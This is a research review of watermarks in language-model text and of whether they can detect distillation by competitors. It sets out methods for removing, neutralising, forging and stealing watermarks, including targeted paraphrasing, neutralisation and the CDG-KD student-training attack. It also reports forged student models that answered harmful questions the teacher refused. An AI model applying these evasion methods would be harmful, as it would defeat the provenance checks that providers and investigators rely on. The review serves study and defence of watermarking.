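There is a general argument that no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. It comes from Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand* (a different team from the one that rebuilt R1's reasoning traces). They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to withstand a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under these premises:

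- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that it can tell whether an altered answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes to an answer, and a reasonable share of these changes do no harm.
- Enough harmless changes can lead from the marked answer to practically any other good answer, so the text eventually keeps no trace of where it started.

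A useful detector rarely flags text written without the key, so nearly all good answers to a prompt must be unmarked. The attacker changes the text a little, keeps the change if the judge approves, and repeats this until the result is in effect a random choice among the good answers. The detector will then flag it no more often than it flags text written without the key.

The attacker doesn't need the key or even the name of the watermarking scheme. It also doesn't need to preserve the text's meaning, since a different essay that would get the same grade is enough. So the argument also applies to watermarks embedded in the meaning.

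Zhang and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could itself be the judge. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sandcastles in the Storm* by comparing automatic judges' verdicts on 795 edited texts with people's verdicts. The best judge reached an F1 score of 77.4%, where 100% would be perfect agreement. An attack makes hundreds of edits, so the judge's mistakes accumulate. However, that judge was a version of GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues expected their premises to become easier to satisfy as models improved. For a program with tests or a problem with a known answer, a distiller can already check correctness almost perfectly.

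It is almost certainly possible to change an answer without making it worse, except when a prompt has exactly one good answer. In that case, the provider has no room for a watermark either.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that turning one good story into a completely different one by small steps may require passing through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject. They also tested whether an edited text can still be traced to its original. They took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. With stronger models used for the few hard cases, the models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests.

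This shows that the proof doesn't describe what happens in practice, but it doesn't show that the watermark survives. A story can lose its pattern of word choices long before it loses its plot. Zhang and colleagues' own experiments with Llama-2-7B show something like this. Their attack lowered the average z-score of the green list from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 preferred the original only slightly, with an average of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. (They averaged this over successful attacks only, which flatters the method.)

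Harel-Canada and colleagues had less success with the same kind of attack, which removed the mark from 26% of the texts on average. Volunteers compared samples of the unmarked texts with the originals and found about 60% of them worse, so the attack removed the mark without reducing quality only about 10% of the time. One way of rewriting whole documents took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take about six hours for a single text, which is too slow for treating millions of responses.

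The objections about cost and quality apply to a long series of random edits, but an attacker can instead use a trained paraphraser, which removes most word-based watermarks in one pass. The objection about quality may still apply to the paraphraser, because its high scores came from an automatic judge, and Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that such judges can be unreliable. Human ratings would help settle how much quality the attacker loses.

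A weak watermark can still trace exact copies and make misuse harder, so Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that watermarks are useless. But a distiller who wants to avoid being caught is more like the determined attacker in their proof than like someone who pastes text carelessly.

### Forged marks

Attackers can also add a watermark where it doesn't belong, which researchers call spoofing. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that someone who queries a watermarked model can learn enough of its hidden rules to write text that the detector attributes to that model. This knowledge also makes the watermark easier to remove. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the secret key of another type of watermark from a few samples.

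*AGMark* (2026) argues that learning a watermark's rules usually takes practically unlimited access to the model, which is unrealistic. This objection is fair for most attackers but weak for a distiller, who may collect millions of responses anyway and would then have an excellent sample of the provider's watermark.

A forger may not need to learn the watermark's rules. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) tests attacks that take a watermarked text and reverse its sentiment or insert abusive sentences. Most of the original words remain, so the detector still finds the mark, and the provider appears to have produced something it didn't. The aims of surviving edits and preventing forgery therefore conflict, because the better a mark survives editing, the more an attacker can change without losing it.

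Forgery matters for distillation because a detection is meant to be evidence against someone. A very high z-score rules out chance but not forgery, since a good forgery has a high z-score too. A laboratory accused because its dataset contains marked text could answer that a third party had planted the text on the web. It could also point out that the provider holds the key and can produce as much marked text as it likes. Either answer would make the accusation harder to prove, even if it were false.

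Defences against forged watermarks are less reliable than watermark detection. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tests for small statistical differences between forged and genuine watermarks. In one set of experiments, the tests caught from 3% to 97% of the forged texts, depending on the scheme and settings.

Krishna and colleagues' other proposal from 2023 may be more useful. The provider keeps every response and searches this archive for passages with the same meaning as the suspicious text. The search should match a paraphrase to its original and find no match for a forgery written by another model. Repeated rewriting weakens this method too. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a 75% drop in its accuracy after five rounds, though it isn't clear whether the rewritten texts still meant the same thing. The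 archive would also lack responses to customers who don't let the provider keep their data, and outsiders would have to trust that the provider hadn't added to the archive afterwards.

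## Can a watermark reveal that a model was trained on another model's outputs?

A watermark can reveal that a student model was trained on another model's outputs if enough of the student's training text carries the mark. A student that learns to imitate marked text also learns some of its word preferences, so its own writing can test positive. Researchers call this watermark inheritance, or radioactivity. They have detected it when only 1% of the training text was marked, but they had to know which responses the student had trained on. When they lacked that knowledge and had only API access to the student, they needed at least 10% in the best results and far more in other tests. A competitor that expects the test can also weaken the mark, sometimes without losing much of what the student has learned.

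### How the student picks up the mark

The student can pick up the watermark without access to the provider's key. If the key puts "rapid" on the green list and "quick" on the red list after the word "a", the teacher writes "a rapid" slightly more often than it otherwise would. Fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs trains the student to do the same.

The student can learn such a preference only if the combination occurs often enough in its training text. How often it occurs depends heavily on the window, which is the number of preceding tokens that determine each green list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a window of one produces 32,000 lists, while a window of two produces about a billion, most of which never come up.

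Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. The student trained on 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each, then wrote 200-token passages without any watermarking software. The table gives the median p-value of those passages, where a lower value means a clearer watermark. For an unwatermarked model, it is about 0.5.

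| Window (preceding tokens) | Green list, δ = 2 | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3 | | 0.006 |
| 4 | | 0.3 |

The strong Gumbel-max result for a window of two comes from text too repetitive for any provider to sell. About a third of the three-token sequences in those passages were repeats, compared with 3% for the original model. The student learned this repetition from the watermarked teacher.

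A p-value of 0.1 for one short passage doesn't mean that the student learned nothing, because a weak preference adds up over more text. But with a long window, the test can fail even on a lot of text. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-7B on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs written by the open model GLM-4-9B. With a window of two, there was no trace of SynthID-Text in a million tokens of Llama-7B's writing, although a smaller student, Llama-3.2-1B, showed it clearly. With a window of three, Llama-7B showed neither SynthID-Text nor the green list. Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, so the window they chose may determine whether their watermarks can detect distillation.

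### Testing a suspect model

Running a provider's usual watermark detector on all of a suspect model's output adds noise, because most of the word combinations in that output never appeared in the watermarked text the model may have trained on. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, got much better results by focusing on combinations that the teacher model uses often.

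Llama-2-chat-7B wrote the 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, used to fine-tune Llama-1-7B. Only some of this text carried a green-list watermark, which used a window of two tokens. The table gives the share of watermarked text that was enough for detection and the p-value reached.

| | Provider has the student's weights | Provider can only send prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which responses the student trained on | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) |
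| Doesn't know | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) | 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

If the provider has the student model's weights, it can feed watermarked text through the student and check which token the student predicts at each point. Otherwise, it has to send the student prompts and test the replies for the watermark. The second method took about 10,000 queries, which any large provider can afford.

Sander and colleagues consider the bottom row more realistic, because a distiller can hide among many other customers. But Anthropic says it has linked particular accounts to particular laboratories. If it kept the responses sent to those accounts, its situation would be closer to the top row. Those records wouldn't have to match the training data exactly. In a test with access to the student's weights and 5% watermarked text in its training data, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on one in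 a thousand of the recorded responses, and about 10⁻¹⁶ when it had trained on one in twenty.

The test can give a false positive if it doesn't correct for repeated text. The provider's prompts contain marked text, and a student that repeats phrases from a prompt also repeats the mark. When Sander and colleagues didn't correct for this, a student that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the API test. When they ignored phrases from the prompt and counted each combination only once, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5. An accused laboratory should therefore ask how the provider's test handles repeated text.

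### Does a watermark lower what the student learns?

In the experiments so far, a watermark hardly reveals that a model was trained on another model's outputs. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama-7B on unmarked responses from the same teacher, which allows a direct comparison. The table's scores for marked text are averages over three window sizes.

| Llama-7B trained on | ARC Challenge (science questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
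|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8% | 34.1% | 2.64 |
| Unmarked responses | 44.5% | 42.5% | 3.99 |
| Responses with a green-list mark | 45.5% | 42.4% | 3.99 |
| Responses with a SynthID-Text mark | 44.6% | 40.5% | 4.21 |

The retained scores range from 0.95 to 1.06, with no consistent direction. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored somewhat lower on MT-Bench with the green list (2.89) than with unmarked text (3.15). That gap is most of the model's gain with unmarked text over its starting score of 2.78, but MT-Bench has only 80 conversations and the two other tests showed little difference.

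The same holds for reasoning traces. *TextSeal* (2026), which proposes a watermark partly to detect distillation, trained Qwen2.5-3B on traces for 5,000 mathematics problems. The student scored 78.8% with unmarked traces, 78.8% with SynthID-Text, 77.7% with Gumbel-max and 81.0% with TextSeal. The student clearly lost nothing important when the traces were watermarked, though the 81.0% score does not establish that watermarking improves training.

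A watermark strong enough to spoil the teacher's answers would probably reduce how much students learn from them, but it would also drive customers away. When Ma and colleagues applied a green-list watermark to a 7-billion-parameter teacher, its GSM8K score fell from 88.8% to 71.2%.

### Washing out the mark

The competitor can try to remove the watermark from the training text, or from the student afterwards. Pan and colleagues tested three methods:

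- Blind paraphrasing. The paraphraser DIPPER rewrites all the training text without any knowledge of the watermark.
- Targeted paraphrasing. The competitor first estimates which words the watermark favours, then makes DIPPER avoid them.
- Neutralisation. The competitor trains on the marked text as it is. When the student runs, software lowers the probability of the words that the watermark seems to favour.

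The competitor estimates which words the watermark favours by comparing the student's predictions before and after training. Knowledge the student gained about a subject changes its predictions differently in each context, whereas the watermark favours the same words after a given token in every context. Averaging these changes over many contexts therefore makes the watermark easier to detect. The competitor doesn't need the key or the name of the scheme.

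The next table gives the p-values for 30,000 tokens from Llama-7B with a window of one. The MT-Bench scores of the marked students are averages over both schemes and three windows.

| Method | Green list | SynthID-Text | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.10 |
| Blind paraphrasing | 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 3.16 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.71 |
| Neutralisation | 0.012 | 0.044 | 4.02 |
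| (Trained on unmarked text) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 3.99 |

On MT-Bench, blind paraphrasing preserved 35% of the student's gain from the teacher, targeted paraphrasing 5%, and neutralisation 94%. Neutralisation took under four hours to prepare, compared with 32 hours for blind paraphrasing on the same machines. On the two multiple-choice tests, paraphrasing did less damage and neutralisation did none.

Some of the damage is probably due to DIPPER itself, which dates from 2023. A good open model from 2026 would presumably make fewer mistakes when rewriting the text, so blind paraphrasing may be a better option for a competitor than these scores suggest.

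Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a faint watermark survives neutralisation and that they tested too few tokens to detect it clearly, although they conclude that it is thoroughly eliminated. With the green list, p was 0.099 for 10,000 tokens, 0.034 for 20,000 and 0.012 for 30,000. The corresponding z-scores are 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2, which grow with the square root of the number of tokens, as one would expect if a faint mark remained. If this growth continued, z would reach about 7 at 300,000 tokens, which a provider can easily collect. The competitor could neutralise more strongly, but it can't check how much of the mark remains without the key.

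Neutralisation also works only if the competitor offers the student model solely through an API. Several of the accused laboratories publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without the neutralising software.

*Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CDG-KD, a method that gets around this by training a student free of the watermark. The competitor trains one student on the marked text and a second on a paraphrased version with a weaker mark. It then generates new text, favouring words to which the second student gives a higher probability than the first does, and trains a third student on that text. The third student needs no special software.

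With Llama-3.2-1B as the student and the green-list watermark with the shortest window, the median p-value rose from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.25. With SynthID-Text and a window one step longer, it rose only from 0.0008 to 0.008, so single responses still showed traces of the watermark. Each response had at most 512 tokens, which is very little text for judging a whole model.

Yi and colleagues overstate how well the student's general ability survives. On average across the watermarks they tested, the third student kept 59% of the gain from the teacher on ARC Challenge and 48% on TruthfulQA. It kept 89% on a mathematics test, but every score on that test was below 6%.

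### Marks designed for distillation

Ordinary text watermarks pass to students by accident. In 2026 several teams designed marks for the purpose.

Ma and colleagues, who also rewrote reasoning traces to weaken student models, used the same technique to plant a secret association. They had a language model work a statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the traces. To test a suspect model, the provider sends it prompts containing the trigger and looks for the target in the replies. Finding the target suggests that the model was trained on the provider's outputs, and this evidence is much easier to explain to a judge than a z-score.

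The table gives the results of 100 trials for each student, with GSM8K problems as the training material. False alarms are trials in which a model that hadn't trained on the marked traces produced the target.

| Student | Detected, 5 prompts | Detected, 20 prompts | False alarms, 5 prompts | False alarms, 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
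| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary green-list watermark was never detectable in the two Llama students in this test. The comparison is a bit unfair to that method, because statistical watermarks need far more text than twenty replies to be detected.

Ma and colleagues found no false alarms in 100 trials and describe the false alarm rate as essentially zero, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%, which is too high for a serious accusation. Planting several unrelated triggers would help. If three triggers each had a 2% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, an innocent model would be flagged by all three about eight times in a million.

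The mark survived three attempts to remove it: deleting the three tokens around every equals sign, paraphrasing with Parrot, and CDG-KD. All three also made the student worse at mathematics. But none of these attackers knew what to look for. A distiller who has heard of the method could ask a capable model to find statements that don't belong in a solution, which would be easier if the same statement appears in thousands of traces. The provider also has to reveal the trigger to prove its case, and competitors can then train the association away. Ma and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their work doesn't show whether the association survives RL.

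*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) takes a less conspicuous approach. It keeps the green lists and the usual detection method, but uses a proxy student to choose marks that a real student is likely to pick up. The paper tests the method on mathematics, dialogue and code, with open-weight and closed-weight students.

All of these marks need text for the student to imitate, so they miss a competitor that uses the teacher only as a grader. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a pattern spread over many scores can also carry a mark. Students that received only scores from the teacher took on a detectable pattern in the form of their answers and in how they solved problems. The mark survived continued training, although targeted removal weakened it. Marking scores could help detect such competitors, but the provider would have to bias its scores slightly for every customer, including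 those who use the model to grade exams.

### Students that can only be reached through an API

The most thorough test of closed students comes from Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*. They work at Meta, and two of them also worked on the test by Sander and colleagues, which serves as their baseline. The older test counts favoured words. The new one asks how training on the suspect's writing would change another model:

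1. The teacher answers a set of prompts under its real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. For each set of answers, the provider calculates how training on them would change a small unmarked model, the probe. It does the same for the suspect's answers to other prompts.
3. It subtracts the changes that answers from unmarked models also cause, because these reflect the subject and not the watermark.
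4. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how well the remaining changes match the suspect's.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1)

If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 0.001. A provider that wanted a p-value of one in a million would need a million keys and would have to generate the teacher's answers under each one.

For each window length, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students of 24 kinds on marked reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students with the shortest window and 45% with the longest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the older test. The new test also remained more effective when the distiller had requested less random responses from the teacher, an easy way to weaken the mark.

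The test can miss students that learned the task well. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 87% on GSM8K after training, but with the longest window the test caught only 24% of its copies. According to the paper, the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a distiller can evade it only by giving up the ability it wanted. That is true of the smallest students but not of Qwen3-8B-Base.

The experiment also gave the test favourable conditions, because every trace in the main runs carried a mark. When Chang and colleagues mixed in unmarked traces, the test did no better than chance if 10% or less of the traces were marked, and it detected more than 90% of students only when at least 75% were marked (with the longest window and a false positive rate of 1%). Sander and colleagues had detected training with only 10% marked, but their student was trained on far more text, with a stronger watermark.

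A real laboratory is likely to distil from several teachers, which may make it harder to detect than one that copies a single provider. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one watermarked with a green list and the other with SynthID-Text. The p-value for the green list rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and for SynthID-Text from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Adding more teachers made detection even harder, while the student's ability stayed about the same.

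The provider also has to guess which subject the competitor wanted its model to learn. The student models in Chang and colleagues' experiment had learned mathematics, and when the provider asked them about code or ordinary conversation instead, the new test caught none of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the provider's outputs.

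### What later training does to the mark

RL has surprisingly little effect on the trace that a watermark leaves in a student model. Chang and colleagues gave their students further RL on mathematics, logic puzzles or following instructions, and the test still detected every student at a false positive rate of 5%. At a rate of 0.1% and with the longest window, it detected about half. The percentages suggest that some groups had only seven students, and a frontier laboratory would run RL for much longer. But it is plausible that the trace survives, because RL reinforces text that the student already tends to write.

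Further supervised fine-tuning makes detection much harder. After the students were trained on unmarked reasoning from other sources, the API test caught only 1 to 2% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Their GSM8K accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points, so a competitor might well do this training anyway and hide the watermark unintentionally.

The mark is still in the model, however. Given access to the weights, the older test by Sander and colleagues detected it in 82% to 97% of these students. The test used the exact traces that the students had trained on, which a provider would have only if it had kept its responses and identified the right accounts. Sander and colleagues had earlier found that, even without the exact traces, the mark was still detectable after a second round of training on human-written text, though the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Gu and colleagues reported that ordinary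 fine-tuning removed the mark, but they looked for it in passages of 200 tokens.

This leaves laboratories that publish their weights more exposed than those that don't, which is a little perverse.

Most of these experiments with reasoning models also assume that the student sees the teacher's full watermarked traces, which commercial providers hide. If a competitor uses another model to reconstruct the reasoning, the student trains largely on that model's words. The provider's watermark can then reach the student only through the answers and any summaries the competitor copies directly. Chang and colleagues found that even rewriting the traces before training prevents an API test from detecting the watermark.

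### What would a positive test prove?

A sound positive test is evidence that the suspect model learned from text watermarked with the provider's key, which account records can't show. The test doesn't show how the text reached the laboratory, which could have obtained it innocently.

Watermarked text can stray into a model's training data through the public web. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry Claude's mark if Claude merely tidied it up. Sander and colleagues mention that workers hired to write training examples may also quietly use a chatbot. Such stray text seems a poor explanation for a positive API test, because these tests usually miss watermarked text that makes up less than 10% of the training data. It is a better explanation for a positive test on published weights, because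 those tests can detect much smaller amounts.

A laboratory could also have inherited the watermark indirectly, by training on an open model or dataset that someone else had distilled from Claude. Yi and colleagues' forging work shows that this is possible, since their final student model learned the watermark from another student's text, not the teacher's. They had deliberately strengthened the watermark, so one inherited by accident would be fainter. Still, outsiders would struggle to tell a laboratory that deceived a provider from one that downloaded a popular dataset in good faith.

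The same forgeries make a watermark weak evidence of where a single text came from. Yi and colleagues asked their forging students harmful questions that the teacher nearly always refused. On one set of questions, the students complied at least 82% of the time, and their answers carried the teacher's watermark. Gu and colleagues built a cruder forger in 2023 and concluded that nobody should use watermarks to blame a specific model for a text.

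Forgery is a weaker defence for an accused laboratory than it sounds. To frame a model, someone would have to get a large amount of forged text into its training data. In a fine-tuning set of 6.4 billion tokens, the size DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1, 10% would be 640 million tokens. A forger could perhaps get that much in by publishing an attractive dataset, but the laboratory should then be able to name the dataset and provide a copy.

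Suspicion of the provider is harder to dismiss because the provider owns the key, runs the test and competes with the accused. A dishonest provider could try 1,000 keys on an innocent model and expect one to reach p = 0.001 by chance. To guard against this, a provider could deposit its key with an independent body before the suspect model appears, and let that body test the suspect and several models that nobody has accused. Chang and colleagues allow an authorised third party to run the test.

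The most convincing case would combine the watermark with account records. If the provider has kept its responses to the suspicious accounts, the tester could check whether the student's inherited preferences are stronger on those responses than on similar marked responses sent to other customers. Text from the open web or a second-hand dataset shouldn't produce such a difference, unless that dataset came from the same accounts. But no experiment here has tried this comparison in a real dispute, and it can't be done if the distiller used accounts whose responses the provider wasn't allowed to keep.
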